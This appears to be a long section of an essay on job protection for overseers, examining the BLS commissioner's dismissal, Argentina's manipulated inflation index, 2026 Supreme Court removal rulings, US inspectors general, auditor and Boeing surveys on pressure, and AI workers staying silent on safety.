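On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Hours later, President Trump ordered the dismissal of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and said, without giving evidence, that the figures had been rigged to make him look bad.

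Large revisions do not by themselves indicate manipulation. The bureau publishes a first estimate before all the surveyed employers have replied, and corrects it as late answers come in. The commissioner does not collect or calculate the numbers, and normally sees them only when they are nearly ready to publish. William Beach, whom Trump appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

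McEntarfer had a four-year term, but by law a commissioner serves it "unless sooner removed," and removal does not require a reason. Trump chose E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the bureau, to replace her. Economists of different political views questioned Antoni's qualifications, and the White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September.

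If the dismissal was meant to produce better numbers, it had no obvious effect in the following weeks, as the bureau went on publishing bad news under an acting commissioner. In early September it reported just 22,000 new jobs for August and revised its June estimate to a loss of 13,000. A few days later, a preliminary yearly check against employers' tax records suggested that the bureau had overstated the number of jobs in March 2025 by 911,000.

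The bureau was hard to intimidate quickly because hundreds of career staff produce its figures by published methods on a fixed timetable. Outsiders can also compare the figures with tax records and private payroll data. Very few safety teams in AI companies have any of these safeguards. A handful of people may know the result of a test, nobody has announced when it is due, and outsiders have no second source to check it against.

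Even so, the dismissal made the bureau's good news less convincing, and employers and investors who distrust the figures may ignore them even when they are accurate. Dropping an awkward survey or delaying a revision would also take longer to notice than publishing a false headline number.

### Argentina's missing inflation

In early 2007, with inflation rising, Argentina's government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics institute. By her account, officials had demanded the names of the shops where INDEC collected prices, names the law required it to keep secret, and she had refused. Other staff who objected lost their posts or moved elsewhere.

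Official inflation then mostly stayed around 10 per cent or lower, while independent estimates were far higher. In a 2013 study, the economist Alberto Cavallo checked the official figures against prices collected daily from the websites of large supermarkets. From late 2007 to early 2011, online prices rose about 20 per cent a year and the official index about 8 per cent. At those rates, a basket of goods that cost 100 pesos would cost 173 pesos after three years, compared with 126 pesos according to the official index.

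A lower official inflation figure helped the government's reputation and also reduced what it owed on bonds linked to that figure. In 2011 the government fined private economists, including Bevacqua, for publishing their own estimates. Removing the overseers inside INDEC had not been enough, because people outside it could still collect prices from shops.

In 2013 the IMF censured Argentina for failing to fix its data. A new government suspended the old index after taking office in December 2015, INDEC published a new one in 2016, and the IMF then lifted its censure. It took about nine years to restore an official figure that outsiders broadly accepted.

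Cavallo's comparison is unusually strong evidence of suppression because it gives an independent measure of what INDEC should have reported. It does not separate the effect of the removals from that of direct orders, new methods or staff who now knew what was expected of them, because all of these happened at once. Studies of central banks also need honest statisticians, since researchers who relied on official Argentine prices in those years would have badly underestimated inflation. For the years before December 2016, Bolhuis and colleagues had to use IMF figures for Argentina because the World Bank's series was not available.

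### Two rulings on one day

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ended officials' legal protection from dismissal at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, but kept it at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

The FTC case began in March 2025, when Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic commissioner because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump did not accuse them of any of these. The Supreme Court had upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), it overruled what remained of that decision by six votes to three.

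Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president. Voters who dislike what the FTC does can hold the president responsible only if the president can dismiss those who run it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that Congress had relied for nearly a century on being able to give some agencies a degree of independence (Roll Call, *Supreme Court stops Trump firing of Fed board member*, 2026).

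The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but dozens of agencies have similar rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of these commissions at will. The Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials, which could affect other federal overseers, including inspectors general.

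Roberts's argument concerns officials who exercise power over other people by making binding rules, deciding cases or suing companies. A statistician who only publishes figures does none of these things. The Court said that not every office necessarily comes with executive power, so Congress might still be able to protect a labor statistics commissioner, but no court has settled this. Maskin and Tirole's model also supports protecting a right to report more strongly than protecting a power to decide. The constitutional rule does not stop a private company from promising its staff whatever protection it likes.

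The second case concerned Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors. Governors serve 14 years "unless sooner removed for cause", while the labor statistics commissioner's term has no "for cause" condition. In August 2025 another official accused Cook of having committed mortgage fraud before she joined the board. Days later, Trump became the first president in the Fed's 111-year history to announce a governor's dismissal.

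In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the government argued that courts could not review the president's reasons for removing a governor at all, or that almost any concern about the governor's conduct would justify removal. Writing for a five-to-four majority of the Supreme Court, Roberts rejected both arguments because they would turn for-cause protection into something close to at-will employment. He wrote that if any alleged misstep could be a pretext, governors would have that danger in mind when deciding "what to say and how to vote". The same worry about candor applies to safety testers, though Roberts reached it by reasoning and cited no evidence of how governors behave.

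The Court did not fully define "cause", but it said the reason must be substantial and that courts should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. It was more specific about procedure. Before removing a governor, the president must explain the evidence, give the governor a way to respond and set a deadline for the response. A written exchange may be enough.

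Cook was also entitled to stay in office while the courts considered her case. A legal victory after several years would be little use to an official who had been out of office throughout. Slaughter had lost her seat at the FTC while her case was pending, after the Court blocked an order that would have kept her there.

The majority justified the exception by citing the first national banks, which Congress had deliberately kept out of the president's control. Critics on both sides found this hard to reconcile with the FTC ruling. Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the general rule, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

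The Court did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, or whether Trump could eventually dismiss her for it. Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook* reported that Trump promised immediate action and said the Court had ruled on a "strictly procedural basis". A president may therefore still be able to remove a governor by following the required steps, but will have to produce evidence, hear the governor's response and persuade a judge that the reason is more than an excuse.

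## Inspectors general in the United States

Inspectors general have weaker protection than Federal Reserve governors, because the president or the head of their agency can dismiss nearly all of them without accusing them of anything. But their work is much closer to a safety tester's. Each one audits and investigates a government agency from the inside and can recommend changes but not order them.

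### An overseer with two audiences

Congress created the present system in the Inspector General Act of 1978. The Senate committee behind the law wanted to end the conflict of interest that arises when auditors work for the person whose programmes they audit. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 inspectors general under this law and a few similar ones. The president appoints half of them with the Senate's consent, mostly at Cabinet departments and other large agencies. Agency heads appoint the other half, mostly at smaller bodies.

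An inspector general reports both to the agency's head and to Congress. The head cannot stop an audit or investigation, except in some cases on national security grounds. Inspectors general have a right to the agency's records, can issue subpoenas and hire their own staff. Twice a year they give the head a report on their work, which the head must send to Congress within 30 days and may not edit. The law also makes it harder to underfund an office unnoticed, because the president's budget must show Congress how much the inspector general originally asked for, and the inspector general can add a comment if the proposed amount would "substantially inhibit" the work.

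The rules on dismissal are looser. Nearly all inspectors general serve without a fixed term. The president can remove presidential appointees, and agency heads can remove most of the others. If a board runs the agency, two-thirds of its members must agree. For 63 of the 70 inspectors general, Congress must receive written reasons 30 days before the removal.

This arrangement falls between removal at will and for-cause protection, because the law requires the president to give a reason but does not limit what it can be. A president who wrote that an inspector general had published too many critical reports would apparently comply, as long as the letter was detailed and on time. The only inspector general with for-cause protection is at the Postal Service, serves a seven-year term, and can be removed only with the written agreement of at least seven of the nine postal governors and three members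 of a separate regulatory commission.

### Three versions of the removal rule

Congress has twice tightened the rule for inspectors general whom the president appoints. A president later tested each version.

| Law | What the president had to do | The test |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Tell both houses of Congress the reasons for a removal | Reagan dismissed all of them on his first day in 1981 |
| 2008 | Give the reasons in writing 30 days in advance | Trump removed several in 2020, citing little more than lost confidence |
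| 2022 | Give detailed reasons specific to each case, 30 days in advance | Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025 with no notice to Congress |

Reagan's dismissals in 1981 drew objections from both parties. He reappointed five of the officials in late March, as Dorgelo, Romig and colleagues recount in *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* (2025). For the next four decades, no new president began a term by removing inspectors general.

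In early 2020 Trump removed five inspectors general and acting inspectors general. One was Michael Atkinson, who oversaw the intelligence agencies and had alerted Congress to the whistleblower complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump wrote that he no longer had full confidence in Atkinson and put him on leave for the 30-day notice period. In 2022 Congress restricted this use of leave and required a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for removals, according to Law & Crime, a legal news site. It also required acting inspectors general to have recent experience in an inspector general's office.

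On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump dismissed inspectors general across the government by a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Agencies then cut off their access to computers and buildings. Counts of the dismissals range from 15 to 18. The White House also sent the email to a deputy at the Treasury, where the top post was vacant, which complicates the count. Cornett (2025), in *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump*, took the Treasury email as a sign that the White House had no specific reasons for the dismissals. Among Cabinet departments, only the inspectors general at Justice and Homeland Security kept their posts.

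The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee asked Trump for the missing notice and reasons, but CBS News reported that they had received no response by late September. A notice requirement protects an overseer mainly by giving others time to object, so its effect depends on whether anyone with influence does. Under the weakest version of the rule, five of the officials Reagan dismissed got their jobs back within about ten weeks because the political reaction was strong, which is more than the strictest version achieved.

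### A report and a dismissal at USAID

In January 2025 Paul Martin kept his job as inspector general of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid. On 10 February his office reported on the administration's staff cuts and aid freeze, warning that $489 million of food was at risk and that oversight of humanitarian aid had become "largely non-operational". Trump dismissed Martin the next day.

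Trump gave Congress neither the required notice nor a rationale. The administration generally holds that the president may remove an inspector general at any time. Government Executive (2025) reported that the White House called the dismissed officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", but the White House did not tie that charge to anything Martin had done. *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026) describes the dismissal as retaliation. The timing supports that view, since Trump had spared Martin in the mass dismissals less than three weeks earlier. But the administration was dismantling the whole agency that month and might have removed him anyway.

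Dismissing Martin could not suppress a report his office had already published, but it could affect what other offices published next. According to Cornett, one employee told Senate staff that everyone "down to our entry level auditors saw that". In the simple model of reporting, such a dismissal raises q even for people who have received no threat. An acting inspector general who had thought a critical report would add 5 percentage points to the risk of dismissal might now think it would add 30, which makes the expected penalty for reporting six times as large.

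### Unlawful dismissals without reinstatement

Eight of the inspectors general whom Trump dismissed in January sued the next month. They asked the court to declare the dismissals void, let them return to work and award back pay. According to TribLive, government lawyers replied that the president could remove them "at any time and with no preconditions" because the law puts the duty to notify Congress in a separate sentence from the power to remove.

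Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September 2025 that Trump had obviously violated the Inspector General Act, but she refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general. Courts normally order reinstatement only to prevent harm that money cannot repair. Trump could have given proper notice and lawfully removed all eight a month later, so they had lost 30 days in office because of the violation. Reyes did not consider that loss irreparable.

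Reyes left open whether the plaintiffs should receive back pay. She also did not decide whether Congress may restrict the president's power to remove inspectors general at all, which she called "a close call". She paused the case until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which ended protection from dismissal at the Federal Trade Commission in June 2026. According to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, she told both sides in July to prepare for a final decision without a trial, starting in late August, nineteen months after the dismissals, with a conference on how to argue the case.

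The ruling allows a rough estimate of what a right to notice is worth. For an inspector general who would otherwise have served another five years, 30 days is less than 2 per cent of the time lost. At a salary of $200,000, 30 days' pay is about $16,000. If an AI company promised its head of safety a month's notice, the promise would add little to L or to the company's reasons for restraint, unless the head of safety kept working during that month and the directors could use the time to block the dismissal.

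### What a count of reports can measure

Well before 2025, researchers had tried to measure how independent inspectors general were in practice. Kempf and Cabrera (2019), in *The De Facto Independence of Federal Offices of Inspector General*, compared 54 offices from April 2005 to September 2015. They took the number of audits completed and investigations closed from each office's 21 half-yearly reports and checked whether these numbers changed with the president, the majority party in Congress or the leadership of the agency. The output of a fully insulated office should not depend much on any of these.

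Kempf and Cabrera found that inspector general offices were more productive when the post required Senate confirmation than when the agency head filled it. Output also varied with who was president and how close the office was to the president, though audits and investigations followed different patterns. The researchers stressed that they had no evidence of anyone directing the inspectors general's work.

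The first result fits the view that overseers do better when the person they inspect cannot dismiss them. Agency heads can usually dismiss the inspectors general they appoint, while only the president can dismiss those confirmed by the Senate. Mayhew and Pike found something similar in the laboratory when they took power over auditors away from managers. But Senate-confirmed inspectors general also have higher rank and mostly work at bigger agencies, where there is more to audit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who can dismiss them.

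Counting reports is a weak way to measure candor. Suppose an office publishes 40 reports a year, of which five criticise decisions by the head of the agency. If the inspector general drops those five and publishes five about missing laptops instead, the total is still 40. Avoiding risky subjects might even raise the total, because small, safe audits are quick to finish, while a single investigation of a Cabinet secretary might take an office most of a year.

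Eichenthal and colleagues point out that inspectors general have mostly been judged on arrests, indictments and money saved or recovered, and they would rather judge them on whether government works better as a result. That is a sensible test of usefulness, but it doesn't measure candor either, since an agency can ignore an honest report. A direct test of candor would require checking the same programmes again, like the repeat checks on chimneys in Gujarat. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, could re-examine a random sample of programmes and compare its findings with what the inspectors general had reported.

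### The fall in output after 2025

Nobody has published such a test of the 2025 dismissals, but the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service has counted inspectors general's reports. Its *Oversight diminished* (2026, updated in August) compares the output of Cabinet departments' inspectors general from October 2025 to March 2026 with their averages for 2020 to 2024. The average office issued 15 per cent fewer audit reports and 25 per cent fewer investigative reports. By the end of May 2026, the average office had 19 per cent fewer staff than in December 2024.

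Departments varied widely around these averages. Eleven issued fewer audit reports and two issued more, with the Department of Education issuing 66 per cent fewer. The three offices with the deepest staff cuts also had the steepest falls in investigative reports.

| Department | Change in staff | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
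| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |

Staff cuts alone could account for much of the decline. If the average office had 19 per cent fewer people throughout the period, audit reports per employee would have risen by about 5 per cent and investigative reports per employee would have fallen by 7 per cent. But some of those people left late in the period or after it. An earlier Partnership estimate, based on the offices' budget proposals, put the staff reduction at 10 per cent. If that estimate is right, audit reports per employee fell by about 6 per cent and investigative reports per employee by 17 per cent. The Partnership suggests that investigations fell more because they are mostly optional, so a short-staffed office cuts them first. That would also let an inspector general who wanted to avoid trouble cut them.

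The government shutdown may matter as much as the staff cuts. It lasted 43 days in October and November 2025, almost a quarter of the half-year the Partnership examined. An office that stopped all work for those days and never caught up would have produced 24 per cent fewer reports even with no change in candor. Many offices probably caught up on some of the work, and some investigators may have kept working during the shutdown. The years 2020 to 2024 also set a high baseline, because they had no long shutdown and the pandemic programmes gave investigators an unusual amount of fraud to pursue.

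Another possible cause is that agencies became less cooperative. Homeland Security delayed or refused its inspector general's requests for information more than 20 times in six months of 2025, according to NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*. The Education Department's acting inspector general complained to the education secretary about "unreasonable denials and delays" and lost the position soon afterwards. Both inspectors general had a legal right to the records. In Adams and Ferreira's model, executives tell an independent monitor less, and these cases suggest that a legal right of access does not always prevent this.

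Comparing departments where Trump dismissed the inspector general with departments where he did not would help to separate these causes, but the second group is too small. Homeland Security had not released its report for the period by mid-August 2026. Michael Horowitz, the inspector general at Justice, was not dismissed but moved to the Federal Reserve's inspector general office in mid-2025, so Justice's office changed leaders too.

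Treasury had no inspector general for Trump to dismiss, and the deputy already running the office stayed on after the January email. But its output of investigative reports fell about as steeply as at Education and Housing, where Trump did dismiss the inspectors general. This suggests staff cuts or another shared cause. The comparison is only partial, however, because the deputy had received an email dismissing him from a job he did not hold, and so had as much reason as anyone to be nervous.

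### What staff say changed

In briefings to a Senate committee in March 2025, one employee said that colleagues were "terrified to do their work" or to report anything unfavourable about their agency. Another said that staff had learned from the dismissals, and from Congress's lack of response, that the Inspector General Act "doesn't protect us at all". The committee's senior Democrat published these anonymous accounts in a report strongly critical of the dismissals, so they may not be typical.

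NOTUS, a news outlet, reported more specific examples in 2026 after interviewing current and former staff. At Veterans Affairs, Trump replaced the inspector general with Cheryl Mason, who had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary. Mason stopped issuing public alerts about urgent problems after the secretary's office complained that they were distracting senior staff. She delayed reports on the department's long-troubled electronic health records. She also removed whole sections from at least one report, which was about how the loss of primary care doctors was affecting the health system. Employees said she had also asked whether they could raise concerns with the department's leaders without publishing them.

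Mason told NOTUS that the alerts were burdensome and had little effect, and that she was waiting for the department's staffing plans before raising concerns about cuts. She had told staff that the deleted sections were outside the report's scope. She said her office remained independent and that she made the final decisions herself. A White House spokesperson said that Trump was restoring "integrity and transparency" and that his nominees were highly qualified.

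Some of these decisions could be reasonable editing. An inspector general has to decide what belongs in a report, and an alert that nobody acts on may waste effort. But bad news is usually lost through softening, delay and omission, and a report missing its most awkward section still counts toward the total number of reports.

If Mason did suppress findings, she may have done so because she shares the secretary's aims rather than because she feared dismissal. In that case, protecting her from dismissal would not make her reports more critical and would only make her harder to replace. The same problem arises when a government appoints a political ally as a protected central bank governor. Fear better explains silence among staff below the inspector general. Anthony D'Esposito, the new inspector general at the Labor Department, dismissed his office's head of investigations almost immediately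 after arriving, two people told NOTUS. That official had been leading an inquiry into the labor secretary. D'Esposito's office did not respond to NOTUS's request for comment. Whatever his motive, a rule that protected only the head of an oversight office would not have protected the official leading the inquiry.

Dorgelo and colleagues also found that inspectors general had published few investigations of alleged misconduct by the administration in its first nine months, although press reports described many matters they could have examined. A whistleblower said that the acting inspector general at the Social Security Administration had an informal policy of not criticising the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group. Serious investigations often take longer than nine months, but Martin's office at USAID had published a short warning within three weeks.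 Dorgelo had worked in the Biden administration's budget office, and the article argues against the dismissals.

### Inspectors general who stayed and were accused of silence

An inspector general can also keep the job by finding few problems or by staying friendly with the officials under inspection. Robert Cobb, NASA's inspector general under George W. Bush, faced allegations that he had suppressed investigations and punished his staff for looking into theft and safety violations. The Integrity Committee, a panel that investigates inspectors general, concluded in January 2007 that Cobb had abused his authority, created a hostile workplace and failed to appear independent of NASA's leaders. All its members thought discipline, possibly including removal, could be appropriate.

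Cobb rejected the findings and told the committee that his relationships with NASA officials helped him in his work. NASA's top lawyer, who had been meeting with Cobb about the investigation while it was under way, then reviewed the case and found no abuse of office or ethical violation. NASA's administrator recommended management training and an executive coach. *Inspectors General* (2007), a House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform fact sheet on this and similar cases, recorded that Cobb was still in office that June. He resigned in 2009.

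Bush could have dismissed Cobb at any time, but this power did not solve the problem. The head of an agency is the official best placed to complain about a lenient inspector general, but has the least reason to. In Maskin and Tirole's model, removability makes officials more careful only if the people who can remove them want the right answer and eventually learn it.

More recently, members of Congress accused Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general at Homeland Security, of waiting months to tell them that the Secret Service had lost text messages from around the time of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Cuffari told his staff in 2022 that the criticism of the office had no merit, and in 2023 he sued members of a panel of other inspectors general over their investigation of him. In 2024 the panel found that he had abused his authority, engaged in substantial misconduct and undermined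 the integrity of his office. It recommended that the president consider removing him.

Trump had documented grounds to dismiss Cuffari in January 2025 but kept him, while dismissing others without giving a specific reason. Dorgelo and colleagues treat this as evidence that performance was not the reason for the dismissals. It does not show that inspectors general had to stay silent to keep their posts. Horowitz also kept his that January, after years of critical reports on the FBI, and Cuffari's office later complained publicly that Homeland Security was withholding information.

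Few complaints against inspectors general lead to a completed investigation. The Integrity Committee received 16,245 complaints between October 2020 and March 2025, which produced 460 cases for review, and it completed 15 investigation reports, according to GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026). Many of the complaints were probably unfounded or outside the committee's jurisdiction. Even so, a president or agency head seeking impartial evidence that an inspector general was suppressing findings would seldom have found any. The committee's future is uncertain because the House has been considering a bill to abolish its parent council and move some of the council's work to the White House budget office.

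The Postal Service provided an early test of whether for-cause protection keeps bad overseers in office. Karla Corcoran, its inspector general, spent millions of dollars on staff events where employees wore animal costumes and built gingerbread houses. She resigned in 2003 while Congress and a panel of other inspectors general were investigating. For-cause protection did not keep her in office once outsiders had evidence of waste. Waste is easy to document with receipts and videotapes, but an inspector general who quietly decides not to open an investigation leaves far less evidence.

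## What auditors and compliance officers say about pressure

Surveys can pick up pressure that never appears in the files. Larry Rittenberg, a professor emeritus at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Patricia Miller, a partner at the accounting firm Deloitte, surveyed about 500 heads of internal audit in North America. Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015) reports that nearly 55 per cent had at least once been told to omit or change an important finding, and 49 per cent had been told to stay out of high-risk areas. Almost 32 per cent said that executives had sent them to work in low-risk areas in order to investigate or retaliate against somebody else.

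### A larger survey with a lower figure

In early 2015 the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, surveyed 14,518 practitioners in 166 countries and asked whether anyone had ever directed them to "suppress or significantly modify a valid internal audit finding or report". Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure* reports that of the 10,055 who responded to this question, 23 per cent said yes, 65 per cent said never and 11 per cent preferred not to answer.

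| Group in the worldwide survey | Had faced this pressure | Preferred not to answer |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 23% | 11% |
| North America, all ranks | 25% | 6% |
| Heads of internal audit, all regions | 29% | 5% |
| Staff auditors, all regions | 20% | 14% |

Rank and region explain little of the gap between 23 and 55 per cent. Heads of audit reported only somewhat more pressure than their staff, and North Americans reported only slightly more than average.

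The wording of the questions probably matters more. An auditor whose boss had asked for a small change, or who later accepted that the finding was doubtful, could honestly answer no to the worldwide question, whereas Rittenberg and Miller counted instructions to omit or modify any important finding. Auditors who had been pressured may also have been more willing to join a study of political pressure than a general survey of the profession. Rittenberg thinks the second survey corroborates the first. It does confirm that pressure is common, but the two rates are too far apart for either to be a precise estimate.

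Rittenberg also reports a "pressure score" of 34 per cent, which combines the people who said yes with those who preferred not to answer. That score is accurate only if everyone who declined to answer had faced pressure. If they were like those who answered, the true figure would be about 26 per cent (23 divided by 88). In China, including Hong Kong and Taiwan, only 9 per cent reported pressure but 26 per cent declined to answer, so a low figure may partly reflect caution.

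Neither figure measures suppression. An auditor who refused to change a finding counts the same as one who gave in.

### Who applied the pressure

The worldwide survey asked auditors who had faced pressure where it came from. They could name more than one source.

| Source of pressure | Heads of audit | Staff auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 38% | 15% |
| Operations management | 25% | 21% |
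| Chief financial officer | 24% | 11% |
| Board of directors | 12% | 7% |
| Audit committee | 6% | 5% |
| The internal audit department itself | 9% | 44% |

CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that 18 per cent of these heads of audit had felt pressure from the board or its audit committee. That figure is the sum of 12 and 6 per cent, but some people may have named both, so the true share is between 12 and 18 per cent. This is roughly 3 to 5 per cent of all heads of audit, including those who had faced no pressure.

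Boards are therefore a much less common source of pressure than executives, but not a negligible one. Rittenberg and Miller found that a strong relationship with the audit committee's chair helped heads of audit withstand management, except where the committee disliked bad news or the chief executive dominated it. The auditors in Norman and colleagues' experiment, who saw reporting to the audit committee as a threat, may have had such committees in mind.

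A head of audit may depend on management even when the board makes the appointment. In the worldwide survey, 65 per cent of heads said the board or a committee made the final decision on their appointment. But management was ultimately responsible for evaluating the performance of 49 per cent of them, and of 61 per cent in North America. An audit executive in Zimbabwe told Rittenberg that management usually writes the review and the audit committee usually accepts it.

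The survey asked heads of audit who had appointed them and whether they had faced pressure, but Rittenberg does not compare the two answers. The comparison would show whether board-appointed heads face less pressure, although companies that let the board choose may also differ in other ways.

Staff auditors most often named their own department as the source of pressure. Rittenberg suggests that inexperienced staff may raise trivial issues or explain them badly, in which case their managers would be right to intervene. Some heads of audit may also have passed on pressure from executives. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations.

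### Penalties that leave people in their jobs

Auditors who resisted pressure seldom reported formal punishment. According to CFO, 33 per cent of them said they had been left out of meetings and 18 per cent said they had lost opportunities, while only 1 per cent had been demoted and 1 per cent had taken a pay cut. Dismissal was not among the main categories, though some respondents wrote in that the company had eliminated their job or outsourced their department. The institute recruited respondents mostly through its own mailing lists, websites and newsletters, so it probably missed many auditors who had lost their jobs and left the profession.

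Compliance officers, who check that a company follows the law and its own rules, describe similar treatment. In 2026 Compliance Week surveyed 328 of them worldwide with the blog Radical Compliance and the software company Case IQ. Case IQ says 70 per cent reported retaliation after raising concerns. Common forms were exclusion from meetings, bad-mouthing by colleagues and unwanted changes to their role. Others lost bonuses or pay rises, received poor performance ratings or lost their jobs.

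This survey comes closer to measuring suppression because it asked whether people had kept concerns to themselves. Forty-eight per cent said that fear of retaliation had at some time stopped them from raising a concern. That figure covers whole careers, so it may include people who stayed silent only once, twenty years ago at another company. When asked about their current employer, 55 per cent said they were comfortable raising serious concerns, 36 per cent said they were not, and the rest were neutral.

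Complaining about retaliation rarely helped. Where someone had reported it, 53 per cent of respondents said the company neither investigated nor took corrective action, and only 4 per cent said it acted against those responsible. Of the 141 respondents who said they had lost a job through firing or a retaliatory layoff, only 13 per cent sued. About two-thirds of all respondents who had sued a former employer were satisfied with the result, usually a financial settlement.

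Those 141 people are 43 per cent of all respondents. The share of compliance officers in general who have lost jobs this way is probably lower, because respondents chose whether to take part and a survey about retaliation is likely to attract its victims. Suppose that only one in five of 2,000 compliance officers had ever stayed silent out of fear, and that 40 per cent of those 400 answered the survey but only 11 per cent of the other 1,600 did. Then 160 of the 336 respondents, or 48 per cent, would have stayed silent.

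Case IQ also has a commercial interest in the findings. It sells a whistleblower hotline and complaint-handling software, and its account of the survey recommends both. That is a reason to be cautious about the suggestion that better reporting channels are the remedy, though it does not make the numbers false.

### Boeing's certification staff

Some Boeing engineers are in much the same position as safety testers in an AI company. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets them help certify that Boeing's aircraft are safe. They act for the government, but Boeing pays and manages them.

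Two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people and drew attention to this arrangement. In a 2019 internal Boeing survey, 44 per cent of these engineers reported undue pressure from management and 37 per cent feared retaliation, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*.

Flight Safety Foundation reports that the FAA proposed penalties against Boeing for letting certification staff report to managers outside the approved structure, and for putting undue pressure on those staff. One case concerned an inspection of a 787 in February 2020. The FAA said the staff had done the inspection properly despite the pressure, so the case is evidence of pressure but not of suppression.

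In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It required the FAA to approve the people chosen by makers of large aircraft to do certification work, and made it illegal for the companies' supervisors to interfere with them. It also created an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture. But Boeing still employed and paid its certification staff.

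The FAA ran its own survey between May and July 2021. Levin, in *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*, reported that 35 per cent of respondents raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues* noted that the survey covered only 32 of about 1,400 certification staff, so the percentage is imprecise and represents about 11 people. They said the pressure was not always overt and could come from fellow engineers trying to stay on schedule. One told the FAA, "I feel undue pressure but I stand up to it."

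An FAA manager wrote to Boeing that the company's influence over how staff were appointed and managed left "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence" (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

Boeing then commissioned a survey from Integrity Lab, a corporate culture consultancy. This time 24.1 per cent were concerned about retaliation for reporting interference, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*. Forty-nine per cent said interference by management had eased, 45 per cent saw no change and 6 per cent thought it had got worse.

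The new law may partly explain the fall from 37 to 24 per cent. But since 2019 Boeing had also been through several investigations and a 20-month grounding of the 737 Max, and had started to reform its safety culture. Staff may also have given an outside consultancy different answers than they gave their employer. The expert panel, whose report the FAA published, later interviewed certification staff who still doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

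Retaliation can take the form of a poor performance rating. SPEEA (2024), the engineers' union, described two certification engineers who had made managers on the 777 and 787 programmes redo and resubmit their work. The engineers' own manager then gave both poor ratings and, according to the union, admitted that those managers had asked for them. Boeing refused to change the ratings, and one engineer left. A rule against dismissal without cause would not have covered the ratings, and a company could later cite them as cause for dismissal.

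### Why protection might not reduce reported pressure

FAA inspectors report pressure even though Boeing cannot dismiss them and federal employees generally have more job protection than private-sector ones. The Mitre Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, sent a survey to 7,000 employees in the FAA's safety division, and 25 per cent responded. AVweb's *Survey Says FAA Inspectors Feel Pressure To Accommodate Business* reports that when companies complained about costly safety issues, FAA managers often told staff to find "win-win" solutions.

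Job protection may still help. It is meant to make it safer for overseers to resist pressure, and executives may keep pressuring them anyway. Reported pressure could even rise when protection works. Suppose 100 auditors each have an awkward finding, and 60 of them drop it before anyone else sees it because they fear dismissal. The other 40 present theirs, and executives tell half of them to change it, so 20 per cent of auditors report pressure. If protection encourages 90 auditors to present their findings and executives object to half of those, 45 per cent will report pressure, although the auditors have become much more candid.

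Surveys can therefore show that pressure is common without showing that protection would remove it, or that people under less pressure are more candid. The compliance survey avoided part of this problem by asking about silence.

### Staff at AI companies

No published survey with a stated sample size and method appears to measure how often safety staff at the leading AI companies withhold concerns. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of a broader group, AI workers, by Movchan Agency, which published the results on its blog in October 2026. Eighty-two per cent of respondents had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54 per cent had done so more than once.

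This percentage means little unless we know how many people the agency asked and how it found them. The question was also very broad, so an engineer who kept quiet about an exaggerated product demonstration would count alongside a tester who hid a dangerous result.

Of those who stayed silent, 42 per cent said they feared an industry blacklist, and 40 per cent said they feared losing equity. For-cause protection could help with the fear of losing equity, since an employee who keeps the job keeps earning the shares. It would do less about a blacklist, because other companies decide whom they hire.

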